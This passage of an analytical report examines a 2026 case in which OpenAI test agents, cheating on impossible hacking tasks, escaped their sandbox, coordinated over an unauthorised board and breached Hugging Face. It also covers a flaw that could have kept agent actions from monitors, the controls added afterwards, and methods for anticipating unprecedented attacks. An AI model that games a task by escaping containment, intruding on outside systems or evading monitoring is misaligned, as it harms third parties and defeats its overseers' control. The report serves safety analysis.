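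The agents were an unfamiliar kind of attacker, but their methods were largely familiar. They used exposed passwords and software flaws, then moved from one system to another as human intruders do. OpenAI writes that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they work faster and can follow many routes at once. Hugging Face cut off its intruder without needing to know it was an AI system, so a threat model built on past human attacks still had some value for the victim, though less for OpenAI, which was responsible for the attacking agents.

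### Other agents that left their tests

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among companies that have reported misbehaving AI systems.

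By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the one at Hugging Face (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The two totals measure different things, since a notice may have concerned something trivial and a single incident may have affected several organisations.

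These totals also don't show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a figure that includes those runs. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). It would be a mistake to apply this rate to other models or tests, because what happened at OpenAI depended so much on impossible tasks and on agents finding one another.

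### Whether precedent caused the gap

Threat modellers who looked only at past attacks would have had no reason to expect an attack without a human attacker. Some of OpenAI's statements suggest that this happened. The technical report concludes that organisations should "no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* summarises an earlier plan for more capable models. The plan mentioned the risk that models would assist with sophisticated intrusions, and its safeguards included access controls, which are useful against people who want to misuse a model.

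OpenAI's rules were also better suited to preventing misuse by customers. The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for it only if it had reached the Critical level.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI had foreseen the hazard and failed to guard against it properly. It had built the sandbox partly to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", and the attack started with roughly that kind of activity. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published two months earlier, listed loss of control as a risk alongside cyber offence. AI researchers had also known for years that models find unintended ways to score well, known as *reward hacking*. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing program from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

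There were also recent warnings. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

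OpenAI was also already using AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the tests involved in the attack. They would probably have caught it, since OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could have extended the monitors to these tests without imagining a new kind of attacker.

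This evidence shows that people had considered a model acting on its own, which rules out the simplest version of the claim about precedent. A narrower version is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI listed cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, and ExploitGym measured whether an agent could hack, not whether it would stay within its task. The company had no evaluation of how often models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym until it created one after the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the attack, also reports that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

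OpenAI's response in early July also fits this narrower version. After the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the main one. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet. Those steps are a sensible response to a human intruder, but OpenAI then launched more agents with the same impossible tasks that had caused the intrusion.

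Poor communication could explain that mistake just as well, since the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and says it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

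On balance, errors in configuration, monitoring and escalation are enough to explain why the attack succeeded. Reliance on familiar attackers may explain why staff underestimated the warnings, but no published document shows that they reasoned this way. Earlier cases of reward hacking may also have misled them. Most were small shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, and people who expected more of the same would have underestimated the scale of this attack.

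### What the developers changed

OpenAI's first changes responded to the specific attack. It stopped ExploitGym, locked away the research model and removed the service that the agents had used to communicate and reach the internet. In August the company also said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

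More broadly, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

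OpenAI replayed the July attack to test the new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach. The test is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had studied the July records closely and already knew what the monitors should find.

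An incident on 20 September was a better test because a model in training used a different weakness to reach the internet, where it contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had therefore improved even for an incident unlike the one in July, but containment had failed again.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out. It had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the live internet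 about two weeks before OpenAI announced its change, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which cites TechCrunch.

Cutting off internet access addresses a wide class of incidents because it does not depend on predicting why an agent would try to leave. But OpenAI has done this only for models in training and in most evaluations. Released models need internet access because customers use agents to browse websites and operate software. For released models, OpenAI relies more on training and monitoring.

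In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses agents must also have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to proceed. This reverses the July approach, in which tests ran unless somebody saw a reason to stop them. The new requirement will help with unfamiliar incidents only if the people who approve safety cases consider risks that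 differ from the last incident.

Outsiders may be able to check whether they do. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for a first round of work inside the company. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

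None of these measures would stop an outside attacker from copying the method. OpenAI expects people to build groups of agents like these and aim them at chosen targets, and it thinks other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be capable enough. A criminal gang using such agents would have a familiar motive, but the agents might still attack organisations the gang never chose.

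## Methods for finding attacks that have no precedent

Before July 2026 OpenAI knew that its models could hack and that models sometimes cheat on tests, but it had no test for a model that did both at once. Researchers have suggested several ways to find such attacks before they happen. A developer can test a model's abilities before choosing which attacker to consider, model attackers who adapt to defences, work systematically through combinations of attackers and weapons, reason from how a danger would work, or pool its data with government intelligence.

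### What statistics can add

Seismologists use statistics on small earthquakes to estimate the risk of large ones. *Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined whether the same approach works for terrorism. It used earlier research showing that deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a *power law*, a pattern in which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor.

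The data covered 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. On the fitted curve, the chance that a deadly attack kills at least *x* people is about 1.57 ÷ *x*^1.38, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer. (The figure of 240 times in the study's main text compares attacks that kill exactly *x* people with attacks that kill exactly 10*x*.) The chance that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people, the study's figure for September 11 in New York, is about one in 35,000. In a decade with about 2,400 deadly attacks, the expected number that large is 0.068, and the chance of at least one is about 7%.

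The same method gives about a 23% chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2006. September 11 was much deadlier than any other attack in the data, but it was not far out of line with the pattern of smaller ones. This is evidence against treating the worst past disaster as an upper limit, as the flood-plain managers did.

The calculation fails if a new kind of attack doesn't fit the pattern. JASON gives the example of terrorists with a nuclear weapon. Suppose an untried kind of attack has a 1% chance each year of killing as many people as September 11. It would have a 68% chance of never happening in the 38.5 years of data, in which case the curve would look the same. But this kind of attack would raise the chance of a disaster on that scale in the next decade from about 7% to about 15%.

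JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts unprecedented kinds of events, and that people shouldn't rely on models they can't validate. It recommended working on smaller questions with testable answers. For bioterrorism, it suggested collecting data on hoaxes, threats, attempts to obtain restricted materials and failed attacks, to see whether these are related to more serious events. Such data might improve estimates of intent like Righetti's, but a developer couldn't use them to work out which new kind of attack to test for.

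### Testing abilities before choosing an attacker

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for capability-first testing in biology. They recommend against building tests around named pathogens or particular attack scenarios.

Pannu and colleagues propose testing AI models first for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. To list these capabilities, they take kinds of research that scientists and US officials already consider risky and match each with something an AI model might do. One example is designing virus variants that evade immunity, the only capability on their list that researchers had already fully demonstrated. A developer would turn each capability into a task with a measurable result, set a threshold in advance, and decide what to do if the model reached it.

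Lists of dangerous pathogens make rules easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues would keep them to control access to the organisms themselves. But biologists can now combine parts of different organisms, so a list may miss a dangerous combination and give its users a false sense of security.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), argues that tests of attack planning aren't enough because they are ambiguous, too narrow, and hard to apply to a model that produces genetic sequences instead of text. The paper examines which AI tools might lower the barriers to each of 11 kinds of capability that the US National Academies assessed in 2018, from re-creating known viruses to modifying the human immune system. One barrier to creating new pathogens, for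 instance, is that scientists know little about the minimum an organism needs to survive. Models trained on genomes might eventually help with that.

This method also depends on the past, because its categories come from decades of debate about risky experiments. But scientists have done or seriously considered many things that no terrorist has tried, so a list based on their work is less likely to stop at anthrax and ricin. Because the list emphasizes pandemics, it gives less priority to toxins and to germs that don't spread between people, and it leaves out most of the other weapons that Hersman and Nelson wanted companies to test for.

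Capability-first testing can warn of an attack like GTG-1002's espionage campaign, as the New York University ransomware experiment did. The method worked much less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because ExploitGym was itself a capability test and measured only hacking.

That attack also shows the method's most serious drawback, that testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. The same is true in biology, where somebody would have to make a dangerous organism, and risk an accident, to find out whether a model's design for it works. Pannu and colleagues therefore favour "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the ability with something safer. The 2025 laboratory trial did this with a harmless virus, but a proxy leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to the dangerous case.

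A model's abilities can also change after the test. One academic group left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for a model of genomes. Within a few weeks, other scientists had further trained the published model on such viruses, according to the 2024 paper. A developer that releases a model openly would therefore have to test what other people could turn it into, which takes more time and money than testing the model as it stands.

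### Modelling an attacker who adapts

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an *event tree*, a diagram that follows a chain of events and gives each branch a probability. Engineers use such trees for failures in nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike faulty valves, change their behaviour in response to inspection. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, part of a 2008 review, objected that the department had treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm each choice would do.

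In a hypothetical case, an attacker can choose weapon A, with expected damage of 100, or weapon B, with expected damage of 60. Past attackers chose A 90% of the time. The government then spends its whole budget on reducing the expected damage from A to 20.

| | Before the spending | After the spending | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep choosing A 90% of the time | 96 | 24 | 75% |
| Attackers choose whichever weapon does more damage | 100 | 60 | 40% |

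An analyst who relied on past choices would greatly overestimate the benefit, because attackers who noticed the new defences would switch to B.

The National Research Council proposed several remedies. The simplest is a red team whose members play the attackers and try to win. Another is to turn the event tree into a *decision tree*, in which the attacker picks the option with the greatest expected damage at each point of choice. A more elaborate model has three stages. The defender chooses a set of defences *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender's problem is to choose *d* so that the worst attack does as little harm as possible:

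minimise over *d* the maximum over *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*)]

For an AI developer, *d* might be a set of safeguards and *a* the attacker's choice of weapon and model. Analysts who thought this way could have anticipated Aum Shinrikyo's switch to sarin. A developer who did so would also ask whether blocking biology questions might push some users towards an open model with no safeguards.

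Using a similar model, JASON found that if attacker and defender agree on how much each target is worth, the best defence makes the most valuable targets equally attractive. Defenders then cannot predict which one the attacker will choose. If the two sides value targets differently, defenders can use the difference to predict the choice, but too much protection in one place may push the attacker towards something the defender cares about more. For example, a developer that made chemical weapons much harder to build but did little about biological ones might encourage a group like Aum to persist with the more dangerous kind.

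The main drawback is that someone has to specify what the attacker wants. The National Research Council assumed that attackers try to maximise the damage that defenders try to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence. This assumption is cautious, because an attacker with a different aim should do no more damage than the model predicts. But a model built on it would not have predicted how some real attackers behaved. Aum's leaders sprayed material they had good reason to think was harmless, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

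Red teams can play attackers with stranger motives, and the National Research Council considered them relatively inexpensive. They can show where defences are weak, but not how to divide a budget among those defences. JASON suggested teams of six to ten people and repeated exercises, since a single team might happen to have an unusual idea. It also reported an argument that sharing the attackers' professional knowledge and experience matters even more than sharing their general culture. By that standard, a red team for AI agents needs people who know how models cheat, not only specialists in terrorism.

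### Sorting past attacks and combining their parts

Another approach is to break attacks into parts and recombine them. Researchers first need to know which parts have occurred together. In *From Factors to Actors*, Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman (2016) used a database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, of 534 cases in which people outside government had plotted with, sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They grouped 175 of the better-documented cases by how closely they matched on nine characteristics.

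A standard statistical analysis gives one average effect for each characteristic. In these data, religious extremists were less likely than others to get as far as possessing a weapon. Breiger and colleagues found that this average hid a group of cases in South Asia where religious extremists were more likely to do so. In a typical case from this group, two men sprayed acid on schoolgirls in Afghanistan. Two other groups both involved biological agents, but one consisted of lone attackers in the United States and the other of religious extremists who worked with other people and also had chemical materials.

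Sorting past attacks and plots into types is a good way to avoid building every scenario around one "typical" terrorist. It can show a developer that its single threat model mixes several kinds of attacker who need different help. But it would not have suggested a combination that nobody had tried, because it uses only past cases.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to generating new combinations. It describes AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether people or AI systems cause it, and whether one system or several are involved. Six dimensions have two possible values and one has three, which gives 192 combinations. Chin profiles six broad risks and draws a path for each from initial hazard to final harm.

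The dimensions would have been more useful than the profiles for anticipating the attack on Hugging Face. Chin's profile of cyber attacks allows for an AI system acting without people, but it describes the harm as intentional and involving a single agent. Changing those two values would have produced a description quite like the July 2026 attack ten months before it happened.

Chin's paths also stay close to past events. He pairs every risk with a historical parallel, such as the 2001 anthrax letters for biological weapons and Stuxnet for cyber attacks. He acknowledges that each path is only one plausible scenario among others. The 192 combinations are easy to list, but someone still has to decide which ones make sense and work out how they might happen.

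### A grid of 60 combinations

A smaller grid shows how a developer might do this. It is only an illustration, and other people would choose different categories. It has four attackers (a lone attacker, an organised group, a state team, and an AI agent with no human attacker) and five means (a contagious pathogen, another biological agent, a chemical weapon, explosives, and a cyber attack). There are three roles for AI:

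- An *adviser* answers questions and solves problems for people who do the work.
- An *operator* does most of the work while people make the main decisions.
- An *autonomous* system chooses its own steps and targets.

There are 60 combinations (4 × 5 × 3). Ten make no sense, because an agent can't be a human attacker's adviser or operator when there is no human attacker. The table shows where the AI-assisted cases already described fall among the other 50.

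| | Contagious pathogen | Other biological agent | Chemical weapon | Explosives | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | none | none | none | none | Operator |
| Organised group | none | none | none | Adviser | Operator |
| State team | none | none | none | none | Adviser, operator |
| AI agent alone | none | none | none | none | Autonomous |

These cases fill only six of the 50 combinations. Five are cyber attacks, and the sixth is Boko Haram's use of AI to design explosives. A fuller search would probably add a few more cases of explosives and hacking. The cases of Aum, Ivins and Breivik show which attackers have used which weapons, but not what role an AI system would play, because none of them had one.

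Another 30 combinations differ from a known case in one respect, and the remaining 14 differ in two. GTG-1002 differed in one respect from what Google had already recorded, because state hackers had previously used AI as an adviser and now used it as an operator. The attack on Hugging Face differed from GTG-1002 in both the attacker and the role of AI.

The companies' favourite scenario, in which a lone attacker asks an AI adviser for help with a contagious virus, is also among the 14. Companies chose it because of the harm it could do, which is a good reason to test a scenario with no precedent. But the same reasoning should lead them to look at the other 13.

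Suppose a developer can afford 12 tests. If it tests only known cases, it will cover six combinations, nearly all of them cyber attacks. It could instead divide the budget like this:

| Combinations | Number available | Tests | How to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a known case | 6 | 4 | Most frequent and most harmful |
| One change from a known case | 30 | 4 | Most harmful, with at least three kinds of weapon |
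| Two changes from a known case | 14 | 3 | Most harmful |
| Any not yet chosen | 39 | 1 | At random |

The random test is very unlikely to find the next attack, since any one combination has only a 1 in 39 chance of being selected. It is meant to check the developer's judgement. If random tests keep finding dangerous abilities in combinations the developer ranked low, the ranking is probably wrong.

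The budget can cover more than 12 combinations because one test often helps with several. A test of whether a model can find its way through a company's network is relevant to all ten cyber combinations. The choice of attacker matters more for deciding how skilled the human participants should be and which safeguards would work.

A grid takes much more work as people add detail. Adding five kinds of target to this one would turn its 60 combinations into 300. A grid also contains only the categories its designers thought of, and a developer drawing this one in 2024 might easily have left out the row for an AI agent acting alone.

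### Mirror life: a danger inferred from mechanism

Scientists sometimes identify a danger by working out how it would happen, even though nothing like it has happened. Mirror life is a clear recent example. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms.

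Nobody has made one. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some scientists also hoped to build a whole mirror cell, partly to learn how life works.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could be extremely dangerous. They included people who had worked towards making one, as well as Pannu and one of her co-authors on the capability list. They had no attack, accident or outbreak to draw on. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape, so they might not control it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.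 The scientists thought that making one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. Scientists disagree about whether a mirror bacterium could find enough usable nutrients, how completely immune defences would fail, and how soon anyone could build one. Some also worry that restrictions would hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Researchers can safely study parts of these questions with the molecules alone, but nobody can test the whole argument without making a mirror bacterium.

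If the warning depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of being right. That is a high probability for a disaster that might be impossible to reverse. Caution would also restrict fairly little research, because few projects need a complete mirror organism.

Pannu and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason not to rely on the record of natural diseases. They cite a 2006 National Academies report, which pointed out that germs often evolve to coexist with their hosts, since killing too many hosts can also harm the germ. Known diseases may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous an engineered one could be.

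The thresholds for new biological weapons, Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical, could cover mirror life, but none of the company tests described earlier mentions it by name. A trial with novices would be of little use, because building a mirror bacterium would probably take skilled teams many years. A better test would measure whether AI, including models built for biology, helps specialists do harmless research of similar difficulty faster. Its designers would have to keep some details private, since a public list of the remaining obstacles could help someone overcome them.

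Reasoning from mechanism could also have helped OpenAI. Someone who thought through ExploitGym's scoring and its unsolved tasks could have predicted determined cheating, and from there an attempt to leave the sandbox, without knowing of any earlier attack. Predicting that the target would be Hugging Face would have been much harder. This kind of reasoning would have been less useful for the anthrax letters, where the difficult question was who would send them.

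The method's main drawback is that it requires so much expertise. The mirror-life warning needed specialists in fields such as immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, who had to check one another's steps. A company can't repeat that effort for every new model. Participants also need some discipline to stop, because clever people can come up with alarming mechanisms almost indefinitely.

### Pooling intelligence with company data

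Hersman and Nelson propose bringing together staff with security clearances from governments and AI companies, which would add current evidence about real attackers. Intelligence agencies may know that a group is trying to buy equipment, while a company may see the same people asking a model how to use it. Pannu and colleagues suggest a narrower system that would let developers securely share their biological tests with one another and with governments. They also note that a US memorandum in October 2024 ordered classified tests of whether advanced AI could create or worsen biological threats.

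Sharing information might have exposed Aum earlier, by getting someone to test the samples the police collected in 1993. It might also have helped with GTG-1002, which Anthropic could detect only because the group used its model. OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible, and better contact with Hugging Face could have shortened that time.

These are mostly examples of catching an attack that has already begun. JASON doubted that poor information sharing was the main reason agencies failed to anticipate attacks, calling this an unproven assumption. It reviewed plans for an exercise in which officials from several agencies would spend two hours a day for a month looking for planted clues. The exercise could show how people share information, but it had no team playing the terrorists, so the imaginary attackers couldn't change their plans after being noticed. Planted attacks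 were also far more common than real ones, so the exercise couldn't show how often officials would raise false alarms.

False alarms are a serious problem when attackers are rare. Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If a monitoring system flags all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 10,000 will be real. Investigators could use government intelligence to decide which alarms to check first, but they would naturally start with people who resemble known suspects.

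Pooling information from agencies and companies can make anchoring worse, because agencies mostly watch groups they already consider dangerous and companies label misuse according to attackers they have seen before. The result is a longer and more current list of familiar adversaries. Pooling would have done little to reveal Bruce Ivins, who helped the FBI investigate the 2001 anthrax letters before he became a suspect. Neither agencies nor companies would have been looking for an attacker that was not a person, such as an AI system.

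Under this arrangement, users also lose some privacy, and the public has to trust conclusions drawn from evidence it can't see, as it already does with much of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

### What attackers want

Critics have long complained that assessments based on capability ignore what attackers want to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized US assessments, including a 1999 list of possible biological weapons by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for concentrating on technology, weak points and worst cases while usually giving little or no weight to what was known about real adversaries. It quoted an intelligence official who warned that focusing on technology alone could lead people to imagine nightmares "not grounded in reality". It added that the government could not use such assessments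 to judge how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease.

The National Research Council also criticised the same department's treatment of attackers that year. But it recommended assuming a calculating attacker who does as much damage as possible, whereas the Center wanted more attention to actual groups. The evidence about those groups supports the Center. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) found that the vast majority of ideological attackers who pursued these weapons had little technical skill, including those who carried out successful attacks. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone attackers had mostly planned cruder and smaller attacks than organisations had, and seemed largely to match their ambitions to their abilities.

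On that evidence, a model in which every attacker seeks the greatest possible damage will exaggerate the risk. But if people aim low because they know they can't do more, an AI system that makes them more capable may also raise their ambitions. Righetti doubled his estimate of intent among people without doctorates for a similar reason. Modest aims in the past are therefore weak evidence that attackers' aims will stay modest.

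The objection is strongest when a government or company is deciding how much to spend. A capability test can't show that a danger deserves more money than influenza or ordinary bombs, and Righetti's figures show how much the answer depends on intent. The objection is weaker as a reason not to run the test. The developer can set aside the question of who might want to use a dangerous ability if the model clearly lacks it, and can use evidence about intent to help decide how strict the safeguards should be if the model has it. The Center itself accepted that capability-based assessments are to some extent necessary, because intelligence about real adversaries is scarce.

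Overreacting also does harm, particularly to scientists who lose access to useful tools. Pannu and colleagues want restrictions on only the few most dangerous capabilities so that most biological research can continue as before. That limits the damage from a false alarm but leaves developers unprepared if the next serious attack uses a capability nobody thought dangerous enough to restrict.

JASON suggested paying more attention to attackers' motives, since removing a motive would prevent even attacks that nobody had imagined. Governments have few reliable ways to remove terrorists' motives, but AI developers have much more influence over the agents they train and test. Without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have penalised cheating more heavily than failure, or taken the unsolved tasks out of ExploitGym. Removing the tasks, however, would have kept OpenAI from learning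 whether a new model could solve them.
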